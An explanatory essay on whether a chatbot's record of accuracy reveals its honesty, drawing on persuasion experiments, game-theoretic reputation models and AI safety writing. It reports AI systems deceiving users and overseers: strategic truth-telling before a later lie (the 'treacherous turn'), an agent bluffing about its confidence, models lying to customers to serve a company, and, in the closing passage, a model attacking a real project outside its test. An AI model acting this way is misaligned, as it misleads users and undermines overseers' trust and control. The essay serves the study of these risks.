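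People who already trust a new chatbot can't become much more trusting, which weakens the case against a good record. Unfortunately, it also means that a deceptive system may be able to mislead people on its first day, before it has any record.

However, the comparison with the first conversation was imperfect, because the assistant had argued for the truth in 80% of first conversations but only half of final ones. The truth is easier to argue for on questions where people are confident. When the researchers compared conversations with the same mix of true and false answers, GPT-5's success rate rose from 74% to 90%. That difference was barely statistically significant, and it was less clear when they instead used all the first conversations and adjusted for whether the assistant had argued for the truth.

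The third experiment suggests a larger gain. Two groups of students had the same four accurate conversations with the always-right assistant and differed only in whether they learned that it had been right. It then misled 67% of those who had learned this and 38% of the others. People may trust an assistant from the start on questions where they have no firm view, while a good record may still increase their trust on questions where they would otherwise keep their own answer.

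The feedback may have made participants doubt themselves as well as trust the assistant. The assistant was always right, so it disagreed with each participant on the two questions they had got wrong, and the feedback showed them that they had been confident and mistaken twice. Self-doubt alone is probably not the whole explanation, because participants who saw only bare statements also learned of their mistakes, and feedback raised their rate of switching only from 19% to 25%. Most people's experience of a chatbot is less dramatic, and a record that consists mainly of answers they already agreed with, or could not check, would probably increase trust by less.

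### Who is easiest to mislead

People's confidence in their original answer mattered in all four experiments. Jones and colleagues combined the conversations in which the assistant's record could not have influenced the result, then estimated the truth advantage at different levels of confidence. When people were 50% confident, the models were about 1 percentage point more successful arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. When people were 90% confident, the difference was about 17 points. Nearly all of that difference came from people who were confident and correct, and therefore hard to mislead.

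That protection is limited. Participants gave only 21% of their original answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those answers were wrong. People also tend to consult a chatbot when they are unsure, so its users are likely to be like the students in the first two experiments, who found falsehood about as persuasive as truth.

Students who rated themselves more expert in physics, logic or probability answered more questions correctly, but they did not seem any harder to persuade. Those who said they enjoyed thinking hard about problems were somewhat harder to persuade. Persuasion was about 4 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase on the questionnaire measuring this enjoyment.

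People who start with more trust in AI may also be more vulnerable to its errors. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, showed 205 people correct and incorrect AI answers to exam-style questions, with an explanation for each. Participants who had said beforehand that they trusted AI strongly rated their trust in the wrong answers at 4.61 out of 7 on average, higher than any other group. But they also distinguished best between right and wrong answers, rating the right ones 5.78.

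In the same study, 30 of the 40 answers were wrong, yet average trust fell only from about 4.9 to 4.5 over the session. Trust in an answer did not measurably depend on whether the previous one had been right. This resembles what Jones and colleagues found when people got no feedback, though Fan and colleagues measured trust ratings rather than changes of mind. People also arrived with strong trust, perhaps because of their experience with other AI systems or because they are trusting in general, so the study doesn't show that a good record makes anyone easier to mislead.

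### The break-even condition

The figures from the third experiment give an idea of how far a record would have to lower the chance of an attempt to make up for the extra trust. Take the 38% success rate without feedback as the rate for an accurate system whose accuracy the user has not been able to verify, and the 67% with feedback as the rate once the user has verified it. Trust then multiplies the chance of success by

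67 / 38 ≈ 1.76

and the chance of an attempt must fall by more than

1 − 38 / 67 ≈ 43%

for the overall risk to drop. If observers had put the chance of an attempt at 3%, for example, the record would have to justify lowering it to below 1.7%.

Whether a record can justify that much depends on how likely a system that was going to deceive people was to produce the same record. If an honest system would certainly have produced it, then by Bayes' rule, starting from 3%, the record justifies that much only if a deceptive system had less than about a 56% chance of producing it. A careless liar's chance would be well below that, but a system that was accurate at first because accuracy was to its advantage would have a higher chance.

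This comparison is only illustrative, because Jones and colleagues planned to test whether feedback changed the gap between good and bad records, which it did, and not to compare those two groups. The ratio of 1.76 is also uncertain, since each group had about 50 people. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1.2 to 2.6, so the required fall in the chance of an attempt could be from about 15% to 62%.

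Other comparisons from the same experiments give lower thresholds.

| Fifth question | Success without a verified record | Success with one | Fall in the chance of an attempt needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and correct (third experiment, without and with feedback) | 38% | 67% | 43% |
| Confident, right or wrong (fourth experiment, a first conversation and the fifth) | 74% | 90% | 18% |
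| Unsure (second experiment and first experiment) | 90% | 95% | 5% |

The last two rows mix true and false answers, and the bottom row compares groups that took part at different times. But the pattern makes sense, because a record can't persuade many more people when nearly everyone is persuaded without one.

Feedback also exposes systems that lie from the start, and the break-even condition for a good record leaves this out. In the third experiment, it lowered the success of the assistant that was always wrong from 48% to 21%. Imagine a group of deceptive systems, some of which lie from the first question while the rest tell the truth four times and lie on the fifth. If *x* is the share that lie from the start, average success on the fifth question is

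with feedback: 21*x* + 67(1 − *x*)

without feedback: 48*x* + 38(1 − *x*)

Feedback protects people on that question if *x* is above about 52%. It also protects them against some of the earlier lies, which the calculation ignores. But if most deceptive systems are patient, feedback on the first four answers makes a lie in the fifth answer more effective.

### Limits of the experiments

Most of these participants were undergraduates at one American university, and all had five short conversations in a single session. In the first experiment, the conversations lasted 1.2 minutes on average. Someone who has used a chatbot daily for two years might trust it far more, or might have learned which subjects it handles badly. Nobody paid the participants for correct answers, so they had little to lose by giving way. The researchers measured their answers immediately, so it is unknown how long the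 false beliefs would have lasted.

The effects were several times larger than in most studies of AI persuasion. This may be partly because the questions were puzzles with no connection to anyone's politics or identity, and partly because the assistant was set up to always disagree on the last question. The ratios are probably a better guide to other settings than the percentages, but they could differ too.

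The models were also instructed to persuade, so the results show how likely an attempt is to succeed, but not how often a model would make one unprompted. When the models argued for a wrong answer, they made outright false statements in 94% of conversations. Across all the conversations, including those with human advisers, only 1.4% contained misleading statements without any false ones. A chatbot with a good record that misled people using only true statements might succeed more or less often than these assistants did.

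### A week of friendly conversation

Trust can also come from a relationship, without a record of accurate claims. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 22 people exchanged messages for a week with two partners, one human and one AI, believing both were human. On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI got 46% to agree and the human partners 18%, and participants also reported trusting the AI more.

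With 22 people, these percentages correspond to about ten and four. The two partners also recommended different apps, which may explain part of the gap. The experiment does not show that the week of conversation made people more compliant, because neither partner made the request on the first day for comparison. Participants also thought they were dealing with a person, so their trust was not in an AI system. Still, the result suggests that a system could earn useful trust without making any checkable factual claims. An auditor who found no errors would then learn little about how much influence the system had.

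### Whether checking restores caution

People could protect themselves by checking what a trusted chatbot tells them. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested this with 477 people who thought they were trying out a new AI health assistant. The assistant gave each of them false information. One of the claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). People found the information more credible when the assistant was more conversational.

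Some participants also saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others had a button for checking whether evidence supported the answer. Clicking it was optional for some and compulsory for the rest. The icon alone did not make people more sceptical. Trust fell only among those who clicked a button, and nearly half of those with a choice did. People who choose to check may be warier to begin with, so the difference between them and everyone else probably overstates the optional button's effect. The compulsory button avoids this problem, but McVerry gives no separate figures for it.

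In the worked example, to bring a trusted system's success rate back down from 67% to 38%, checking would have to protect 43% of the people the system would otherwise mislead. That would just about happen if nearly half of users checked and every check exposed the falsehood. But participants in the health experiment were using the assistant for the first time. Users who have checked a chatbot's claims for months and found them all correct have less reason to keep checking, and may have stopped by the time it misleads them.

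## Why a dishonest adviser might tell the truth at first

A dishonest adviser may have good reasons to tell the truth for a long time. If people catch it lying early, it loses its audience for little gain, whereas a run of accurate advice may get a more important lie believed later. Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Their models were meant for people such as spies, stock-market gurus and policy experts, and centre on a strategic adviser, who tells the truth only when that serves its own ends. The models apply to a chatbot only if the chatbot, or the company that runs it, pursues some aim across many conversations.

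### Friends and enemies

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled someone who must decide whether to trust an adviser with unknown motives. In a simple version of the game, the adviser is either a friend, who wants the listener to decide well, or an enemy, who wants the listener to decide badly. They meet for several rounds, and some rounds matter more than others. Each round has four steps:

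1. The adviser learns which of two equally likely answers is right.
2. The adviser gives the listener an answer, which may be false.
3. The listener decides how far to rely on it.
4. Both find out the right answer, and the listener revises the probability that the adviser is a friend.

Friends always tell the truth, so a single lie exposes an enemy, and the listener ignores its advice from then on. The enemy therefore wants to save its lie for a high-stakes round, and tells the truth until then. *Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) describes such a partnership as lasting until one side exploits the other's trust for gain.

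A two-round game shows how much bigger the later stakes have to be for a dishonest adviser to tell the truth at first. Suppose the listener starts 90% sure that the adviser is a friend rather than an enemy. In each round the listener puts a probability on each answer and loses the square of the probability placed on the wrong one. An enemy gains whatever the listener loses. The second round counts *w* times as much as the first.

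In the second round, the enemy has no future to protect and lies. If the listener is still 90% sure of the adviser, the enemy gains 0.9² × *w* = 0.81*w*. If the enemy has already exposed itself, the listener ignores the advice and puts 50% on each answer, so the enemy gains only 0.25*w*. Its reputation is worth the difference, 0.56*w*. In the first round, a listener who expects even enemies to tell the truth will believe the answer completely, so a lie would gain the enemy 1 and the truth would gain it nothing. The enemy tells the truth if

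0.56*w* > 1, or *w* > 1.8

For a dishonest adviser to tell the truth at first, the second round has to matter nearly twice as much as the first. If the two rounds matter equally, the adviser lies at once. The required ratio also depends on the listener's initial trust. If that trust is only 60%, the second round has to matter about nine times as much as the first, because the adviser has less trust to protect.

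If every enemy would tell the truth in the first round, the listener learns nothing about the adviser's motives from a truthful answer. A listener who reasons correctly stays 90% sure that the adviser is not an enemy, so an enemy who tells the truth keeps the trust it started with but gains none. The record itself makes the listener easier to deceive only if some enemies lie early, so that a truthful first answer is evidence of good motives, or if the listener reads too much into the record.

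### The game with real players

People read too much into an adviser's record of honesty, at least at first. In *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, Ettinger and Jehiel (2021) had students in Paris play a version of Sobel's game over 20 rounds, with the fifth round counting five times as much as any other. A fifth of the advisers were computers programmed to tell the truth. The rest were people who earned more the further they misled the listener.

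About 28% of the human advisers told the truth for four rounds and lied in the fifth, twice the share that the theory predicts for players who reason perfectly. They averaged 361 points over the first five rounds, compared with 292 for advisers who lied earlier. A listener was more likely to face an adviser using this tactic than a truthful computer. Yet among listeners who had seen four true answers, 57% kept growing more trusting through the fifth round, and only 24% became more cautious in that round.

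The experimenters had told these listeners how often human advisers lied overall, but not what the advisers wanted. In another version, listeners knew that the advisers gained from misleading them. The tactic still did well in the first two games, but after that any advantage over other tactics was not statistically significant. People can evidently learn to be suspicious of a clean record when the stakes rise. However, these students knew exactly which round mattered most and could learn from being deceived in earlier games.

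### One hundred true claims

Bayes' rule shows how much a run of true claims should reassure an observer. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an adviser is dishonest, which is odds of 1 to 9, and that an honest adviser never makes a false claim. After a run of true claims,

odds of dishonesty = 1/9 × P(all claims true | dishonest)

Suppose there is a 10% chance that an adviser is dishonest, and we check 100 of its claims and find no lies. If a dishonest adviser would lie in 5% of its claims, it would have a 0.95^100 ≈ 0.6% chance of passing, so the probability that this adviser is dishonest drops to about 0.07%. But if a dishonest adviser would tell the truth whenever someone was checking, it would be certain to pass, and the probability would stay at 10% even after a million checked claims.

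An observer usually doesn't know which kind of dishonest adviser to expect. Suppose that of the 10%, 8 percentage points are careless liars who lie in 5% of claims and 2 are patient ones who tell the truth whenever someone checks. After 100 true claims, the probability of dishonesty is

(0.02 + 0.08 × 0.006) / (0.90 + 0.02 + 0.08 × 0.006) ≈ 2.2%

The record has removed most of the risk that the adviser is dishonest, since nearly all careless liars would have failed by now. More true claims would hardly help, because nearly all the dishonest advisers who could have this record are patient ones who tell the truth at first. True claims alone can't bring the probability of dishonesty below about 2.2%, so an observer would need another kind of evidence to lower it further.

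A patient liar needs to know when lying is safe. If it can't tell which claims someone will check, it has to treat them all as risky and lie only when the gain is worth it. Secret checks therefore make an adviser more truthful, but they don't necessarily reveal its goals.

### Lies that pass for mistakes

In Sobel's game, one false statement exposes an enemy, because friends are never wrong. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, dropped that assumption. Their advisers, such as company insiders and financial gurus, have private but imperfect information about an asset. Honest advisers sometimes make bad predictions, so the public can't be sure that a bad prediction was a lie. Dishonest advisers can therefore manipulate prices repeatedly without the public ever fully finding them out. They alternate between telling the truth, which builds their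 reputation, and lying, which uses it up.

A small example shows how much cover honest mistakes provide. Suppose again that 10% of advisers are dishonest, that everyone's private information is right 90% of the time, and that a dishonest adviser has just reported the opposite of what it believes. Its report is then false 90% of the time, compared with 10% for an honest adviser. If the report turns out to be false, the probability that the adviser is dishonest is

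(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%

If everyone's information were perfect, a false report would raise the probability that an adviser is dishonest from 10% to 100%. If that information were right only 70% of the time, the probability would rise to just 21%. A dishonest adviser may also gain credit for being right when its lie happens to be true.

Language models make many honest mistakes, so a deceptive model could pass off its lies as errors. This becomes harder as honest systems become more accurate, because each remaining falsehood looks more suspicious. However, people would also trust the systems more, which could make an undetected lie more harmful.

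### Honest advisers who hide the truth

Concern for reputation can also lead a well-meaning adviser to lie. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) gives the example of a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. A racist adviser would also oppose affirmative action. If the social scientist gives an honest opinion, the policymaker will think the social scientist is more likely to be racist and discount their advice on other issues. An adviser who cares only about good policy may therefore misstate this opinion so that their later advice has more influence.

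In Morris's model, a good adviser wants what the decision-maker wants, while a bad one always pushes in the same direction. Both have imperfect information. Suppose the decision-maker is 90% sure that the adviser is good, the adviser's information is right 75% of the time, and a bad adviser would recommend against the policy whatever it knew. If the adviser recommends against the policy and turns out to be right, the decision-maker's confidence in the adviser becomes

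(0.9 × 0.75) / (0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 1) ≈ 87%

The adviser loses standing despite being right. If the recommendation turns out to be wrong, confidence in the adviser drops to 69%. An adviser who recommends the policy would be certain to look good, because a bad adviser would never recommend it. If future decisions matter enough compared with the present one, the good adviser will stop being candid, and the decision-maker will learn nothing from the advice.

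A company that wants its chatbot to look neutral could also be tempted to train it to avoid a true statement that one political side likes to quote. An accuracy audit would not detect the omission.

Whether this problem arises depends on what the bad adviser wants. The enemy in Sobel's model wants the listener to be wrong in either direction, so no answer is suspicious in itself and a friend can safely tell the truth. The problem also goes away if the adviser can later prove what it knew, because reputation can then enforce truthfulness.

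Morris distinguishes this cost from two possible benefits of reputation. The bad adviser may give less biased advice to protect its reputation, which Morris calls the discipline effect. The decision-maker may also learn from the advice whether the adviser is good or bad, which is the sorting effect. These benefits partly conflict, because when a bad adviser behaves like a good one, its record reveals less about which it is.

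### What a lie has to be worth

A simple calculation shows when lying pays. Suppose that being trusted earns an adviser 1 per round, for example in fees, and that the adviser values each round at 0.9 of the one before. This ratio is the discount factor. It can reflect impatience, or a 10% chance each round that the relationship will end. All future trust together is worth

0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9

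Now the adviser has a chance to tell a lie that would bring in a prize *B* instead of the usual 1. Listeners catch the lie with probability *p* and never trust the adviser again if they do. Telling the truth is worth 1 + 9, and lying is worth *B* + 9(1 − *p*). Lying therefore pays if

*B* > 1 + 9*p*

If listeners are certain to catch a lie, lying is worthwhile only when the prize exceeds 10, the value of being trusted for ten ordinary rounds. The threshold falls to 5.5 if they catch half of all lies, and to 1.9 if they catch one in ten. These thresholds are the same whether the prize is available once or in every round. The table repeats the calculation for other discount factors.

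| Discount factor | Value of future trust | Threshold, lie always caught | Threshold, caught half the time | Threshold, caught one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 10 | 5.5 | 1.9 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 100 | 50.5 | 10.9 |

If listeners have a reasonable chance of catching a lie, an adviser that expects to give advice for a long time is tempted to lie only for a large prize. But an adviser that is rarely caught will lie for a prize equal to what it earns in eleven ordinary rounds, even with a discount factor of 0.99.

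More trust gives the adviser more to lose. If people rely on it twice as much and it earns 2 per round, the threshold doubles to 2 + 18*p. But people who trust an adviser may also check it less. Suppose that as trust doubles, p, the chance of catching a lie, falls from 50% to 10%. The threshold then falls from 5.5 to 3.8, so a smaller prize is enough to tempt the adviser to lie, even though it has twice as much to lose.

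Trust can also increase the prize for lying, since more people believe the lie or act on it. At the success rates that Jones and colleagues found among confident, correct participants, a verified record would raise the expected prize by about three-quarters for an adviser paid only for successful lies. If the prize grows as fast as the everyday earnings from trust, the adviser's choice between lying and telling the truth doesn't change. The danger is greatest when trust lets an adviser influence something far more important than its ordinary work, such as a close election or the sale of a company.

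The threshold also affects how much a clean record shows. Suppose a prize big enough to tempt a dishonest adviser comes up once in 1,000 rounds. Such an adviser has a 90% chance of telling the truth for 100 rounds because nothing has tempted it. If observers had put the probability of dishonesty at 10%, 100 true claims would lower it only to 9.1%. Better detection raises the threshold, which makes lies rarer but also makes a record from low-stakes rounds less informative about what the adviser will do when the stakes are high.

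### The Confidence Game

In the models so far, the only unknown is whether the adviser is honest. Someone who uses an AI system also has to find out whether it is good at the task, and a failure can mean either that the system lacks ability or that it misrepresented its chances of success. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) treats honesty and ability as separate unknowns.

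In each round of the game, a user has a task and can either do it or pay an AI agent a fee, smaller than the cost of doing it, to attempt it. The agent privately learns whether it will probably succeed or probably fail, and reports high or low confidence. A more able agent more often gets tasks it can do. Honest agents report what they know. Strategic agents report whatever will earn them the most in fees, which they receive whether or not they succeed. Users see how well the agent does only if they hand over the task, so an agent that expects to fail can hide its weakness by reporting low confidence and letting the user do the work.

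The user should delegate if the expected chance of success is above

1 − (*e* − *c*) / *r*

where *e* is the cost of doing the task, *c* is the agent's fee and *r* is the value of success. With invented values of 4, 1 and 10, the agent needs a better than 70% chance of success to be worth hiring.

Arghal and colleagues proved that a strategic agent will not report with full honesty in any equilibrium of the two-round game. An equilibrium is a situation in which neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour. Suppose the user expected every agent to be honest. If an agent reported high confidence and then failed, the user would blame bad luck. A strategic agent could therefore bluff on a hard task, collect the fee and keep its reputation. Since it would lose nothing by bluffing, it would do so, and the user's expectation would be wrong.

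How much the agent bluffs depends on its reputation. If users trust it enough to hire it again after one failure, it bluffs on every hard task, however much it values future fees. If a failure would lose it the next job, it compares the present fee with the chance of failing multiplied by the value of the next fee. The threshold for lying uses a similar comparison, with getting caught in place of failure. An agent that values the next fee enough bluffs only some of the time, but it bluffs more often as users become more trusting, because they are more willing to forgive a failure.

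Human advisers may gain similar freedom from a reputation for competence. *Too good to be truthful* (Schottmüller, 2016) models a client who repeatedly consults the same adviser, who earns a bonus for recommending one particular option. An adviser whose competence is in doubt has to give good advice to keep the job, while one with an excellent reputation can recommend the bonus option and blame the poor result on bad luck. The client is least likely to fire an adviser of uncertain ability, because the uncertainty discourages bad advice.

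Arghal and colleagues then put a language model in the strategic agent's role. They told it its true chance of success on each task, so it could not overstate its confidence out of ignorance. They used a calculation in place of a human user and varied how much that user trusted the model's honesty and ability, and how much the future mattered, in 100 combinations. The model claimed high confidence on 98% of the tasks it had been told it would probably complete and on 56% of those it had been told it would probably fail.

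The 56% average includes combinations in which no report would have persuaded the user. The model bluffed 72% of the time in situations where the theory predicts that an agent should always bluff. It seems to have held back because it underestimated its chance of success, rather than out of honesty. The user was certain to accept a high-confidence report in these situations, but the model's estimates of that chance averaged only 68%. When its own estimates implied that one report would be more profitable than the other, it chose that report 95% of the time.

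A second test used real multiple-choice mathematics questions, for which the model had to judge its own chances of being right. When the researchers simply asked for its confidence, the model was overconfident by about 10 percentage points. In the game, it was overconfident by 19 points, and its stated confidence became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Among answers given with at least 90% confidence, 87% were right outside the game and 74% in it.

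Knowing about the bluffing would only partly protect users. Arghal and colleagues estimate that the model's behaviour in the first test would make a trusting user lose 68% of what they could have gained from an honest agent. Of that loss, 71% comes from information that the reports no longer contain, so even a user who knew exactly how the agent behaved could not recover it.

The experiment shows that a model can follow the incentives of a strategic adviser when assigned that role, but not that models take on the role unprompted or keep such an aim between conversations. It also shows that even an agent with a reputation to protect may mislead people from the first round if it expects them to forgive the failures.

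### Reputation as discipline

The same theory gives a reason for optimism. A strategic adviser that is waiting for a better opportunity to deceive gives accurate advice in the meantime, and if the opportunity never comes, it may never lie. Sobel offers his theory partly to explain how people can sustain long relationships without binding contracts. Users who want good answers may not care whether a chatbot tells the truth out of principle or self-interest, as long as telling the truth remains in its interest.

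A dishonest adviser's incentive to tell the truth early seems to disappear if both sides know when the relationship will end. In the last round, the adviser has no reason to protect its reputation and will lie. If the listener expects that and ignores the advice in that round, the adviser has no reason to protect its reputation in the round before either, and so on back to the first round. This happens in Schottmüller's model when the number of rounds is fixed, and the client never asks for advice.

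Even a small chance that an adviser is honest can give a dishonest one a reason to tell the truth at first. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain the classic case of a chain of shops that faces one potential competitor after another. If there is any chance, however small, that the chain is the kind that always fights competitors, even an ordinary chain benefits from looking like that kind. Competitors stay away until a certain number of rounds from the end, and this number doesn't grow with the length of the game. Advice is a different game, but the same reasoning suggests that a dishonest adviser could imitate an honest one for most of a long relationship and cheat only near the end.

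Fudenberg and Levine proved in 1989 that a very patient player can earn almost as much from reputation as it could by publicly binding itself to the strategy that suits it best. If the player follows that strategy in every round, the other players can doubt it only a limited number of times before they come to expect it. This gives an adviser that would choose to bind itself to honesty a strong reason to be honest. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) stresses that the result depends on the player expecting, with high probability, very many more rounds.

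The prospect of losing future trust deters lying when the most valuable lie available is worth less than 1 + *p* times the value of that trust. Listeners therefore have to be able to discover lies, and a wrong date is easier to discover than a slanted summary. Whoever decides whether to lie also has to care about losing that trust. An employee who secretly changes a chatbot's instructions may not care much about the company's reputation.

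Concern for reputation can fail to keep an adviser honest when a single lie can bring an exceptionally large gain, when a lie can easily pass for an honest mistake, or when people trust the adviser so much that they forgive failures. Morris's bad adviser illustrates the last case. Even when the second round matters ten times as much to it as the first, it lies most of the time if its reputation is very high or very low, because one more report will hardly change what people think. It tries to build its reputation mainly when people are unsure whether to trust it.

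People who depend on an adviser can improve their position by controlling the stakes. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) shows that when there may be a large conflict of interest, the best arrangement starts with small decisions and moves on to larger ones. The larger the possible conflict, the smaller the first decisions should be and the faster they should grow. In the model, the listener, rather than the adviser, may have hidden aims, and the adviser stops giving useful information once those aims become clear. At each stage, the listener expects to gain just enough from future dealings to make good behaviour as attractive as cheating.

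However, this schedule leaves the largest decisions until the end, when a dishonest adviser has the least left to lose. An organisation could instead limit how much depends on any one piece of advice. In the earlier example, with a discount factor of 0.9 and half of lies caught, it would want a second, independent opinion whenever a lie could be worth more than 5.5 ordinary rounds to a dishonest adviser. If the adviser learns that it is about to be replaced, future trust becomes worthless to it and the threshold falls from 5.5 rounds to 1.

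## What a record of accuracy says about a model's motives

The strategic adviser in the credibility models has an aim that lasts from one round to the next, and picks each answer to serve it. A language model may have no such aim. Developers train it by rewarding some replies and penalising others, which strengthens whatever inside the model produced the rewarded ones. That could be a tendency to be truthful, a set of habits, or a drive to score well, and developers have no simple way to find out which.

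A model could have an accurate record for at least three reasons. It may be generally honest, stating what it believes to be true whatever the subject, stakes or audience. It may be situationally honest, having learned to be accurate in situations like the audited ones, in which case its behaviour elsewhere is unknown. Or it may be strategically honest, being accurate because this serves some other aim, in which case it will mislead people once misleading them serves that aim better.

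| Source of the record | Familiar task, no reason to lie | Unfamiliar task | Profitable lie that nobody is likely to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| General honesty | Accurate | Accurate | Accurate |
| Situational honesty | Accurate | Could go either way | Could go either way |
| Strategic honesty | Accurate | Accurate unless a lie pays | Misleading |

The 2024 fact-check of the debunking chatbot belongs in the first column, because the chatbot nearly always argued for the truth. All three sources would have produced about the same score.

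Only strategic honesty involves a plan, but a situationally honest model can mislead people just as badly in a new situation. Proving that a model isn't scheming therefore would not make its record of accuracy a good guide to everything else it does.

### Bostrom's argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that good behaviour by a weak AI system is poor evidence about a stronger one. If developers kept a system in a closed environment until it had behaved well for a long time, a system with friendly aims would pass, but so would a hostile one clever enough to see that misbehaving would get it shut down. Bostrom used the term "treacherous turn" for what happens when the hostile system later becomes too strong for anyone to stop and no longer has a reason to behave.

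The argument depends on several premises. The system must have an aim that reaches beyond its present task and conflicts with what people want. It must recognise that acting on the aim now would fail, and expect a better chance later. It must be able to hide the aim from people who study its behaviour, and the aim must survive any further training in the meantime. If any of these premises is false, good behaviour by the weak system is stronger evidence about its motives. For example, a system with hostile aims and little skill at hiding them would probably reveal them early.

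Bostrom also described a turn that involves no pretence. A system built to make its sponsor happy may at first have no better method than being useful. If it later becomes able to stimulate the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain, the same aim could lead it to do that instead. This version assumes much less than the first, only that new abilities give a system options that its record doesn't cover.

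A system that aims to mislead people also has less reason to wait than one that aims to seize power. Existing chatbots can already persuade people to believe conspiracy theories, so a system that aimed to mislead ordinary users could start today. It would have reason to wait only if it could gain more later, for instance by advising a government.

In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) calls contexts in which an AI system could really succeed in going rogue "dangerous inputs". Developers can watch a system on safe inputs as often as they like, but they can't safely do so on dangerous ones. They have to infer how it would behave there, and Bostrom attacks this inference.

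### Could a chatbot keep up a long deception?

There are good reasons to think that the strategic adviser is a poor model of today's chatbots. A swindler who spends months winning someone's confidence has to remember doing so, but many chatbot conversations start with no memory of earlier ones. In those conversations, the model receives the system prompt and the user's message, but no record of what it told the same person last week.

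This protection is weakening because some products now have memory features, which save notes about a user or retrieve earlier conversations. It was never complete, because trust can grow as long as the user remembers the accurate answers, even if the model doesn't. Every copy of a model has the same trained parameters. If training had left the model with a disposition to answer accurately except on one subject, every copy would share it without needing to know about the others. A system prompt can also give every copy the same aim, as the conspiracy experiments showed.

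A long deception also needs stable aims, and models' characters are often unstable. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) calls their apparent personality traits "highly fluid and liable to change unexpectedly". A model whose character can change halfway through a conversation seems unlikely to be working towards a goal years away. But this instability also weakens the case that the record reflects general honesty, because it makes a model's usual behaviour a poorer guide to its behaviour in unusual conditions.

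The aim could also be something simple that training reinforces. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, present the view that current training methods produce models whose aim is a high score, and that penalising cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. Such a model would be accurate wherever it expected someone to check, without needing a grand plan or any memory of earlier conversations.

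Another consideration is the large number of conversations in which nothing seems to have gone wrong. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety*, objects to counting alignment failures as evidence while ignoring successes. People who became more worried in 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved erratically under the name Sydney, should become somewhat less worried if later chatbots don't do the same.

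Carlsmith is right that successes count, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a chatbot misled people in one conversation in 1,000, and only one victim in 100 noticed and complained publicly. A million conversations would produce about ten complaints, and the chance of no complaints would be less than one in 10,000. Mass use can therefore expose a common kind of lie even when most victims never notice it.

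A record of accuracy is much less useful for detecting lies that victims almost never discover, or that depend on rare circumstances, than for detecting other lies. Because copies of a model share the same dispositions, a million conversations about recipes and homework repeatedly test nearly the same thing. They reveal little about what the model would do if it managed someone's savings.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger considers most current models pretty well aligned but is still very worried about future ones. These views are compatible because a long record is evidence mainly about the models that produced it.

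### Eighteen models with a reason to lie

An audit reveals more about a model's motives when the model knows the truth and has something to gain by denying it. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (August 2026) tested 18 models in this situation. Each played a customer-service agent for a company whose interests conflicted with the customer's. For example, a customer might be entitled to a refund to the original card when the company would rather keep the money. The agent knew what the company preferred, but nobody told it to lie.

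Before each conversation, the researchers asked the same model a neutral question about what the customer was entitled to. They counted only cases where it answered correctly, so they would not mistake ignorance for deception. The main analysis used 64 cases in eight fields, from airline refunds to debt collection. The customer was another language model, which started with low, medium or high trust in the agent. A third model judged whether the agent had lied, and it had to quote the agent's exact words.

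On average, the agents lied in 24–25% of cases at every level of trust. When the prompt explicitly told them to deny the claim and give a false explanation, they lied in about 69%.

Hardly any of the models lied at close to the average rate of a quarter. Six, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, lied without being told to in fewer than 5% of cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9–16%, and the other eleven in roughly 22–54%. The fields in which lies were common also varied by model.

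The neutral question is a small test of accuracy, and every lie that counted came from a model that had just answered it accurately. On those cases, an auditor who asked only neutral questions would have given a perfect score to both Claude Opus 4.8, which almost never lied to the customer, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which lied in more than half of its conversations. For the models that lied often, accuracy on neutral questions clearly did not reflect general honesty.

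A model that rarely lies when it has an incentive may still lie when told to. MiniMax-M2.7 lied in 3–5% of cases when it only had an incentive to lie and in more than 80% when told to. GPT-5.5 did not lie in either condition, which is better evidence of general honesty than a high accuracy score, but the evidence covers only customer service.

Trust had a large effect on whether lies worked. For the eleven models that lied most, a lie succeeded if the customer failed to catch it and, in every field except debt collection, the agent also withheld what the customer was entitled to. The success rate rose from about 18% at low trust to 58% at high trust, while the models lied in about 38% of cases throughout. Multiplying the two probabilities gives

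low trust: 0.38 × 0.18 ≈ 7% of customers successfully deceived

high trust: 0.38 × 0.58 ≈ 22%

The risk tripled although the models were no more inclined to lie. However, the researchers designed the simulated customer to check less when it trusted more, so the risk was bound to rise, and the size of the increase may not apply to people.

A strategic adviser would probably lie more often to customers who were likely to believe the lie, but these models didn't. However, they could only infer a customer's trust level from the customer's replies. The steady rate of lying looks more like a habit of serving the company than a calculation about each customer, though it doesn't rule out a strategy based on something else.

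### Stated judgement and conduct

People sometimes judge a model by asking what it thinks it should do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, investigated a case in which the answers were a poor guide. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project unrelated to the test. The model had written that the project's maintainer was simulated. No real-world harm resulted, according to AISI (2026).

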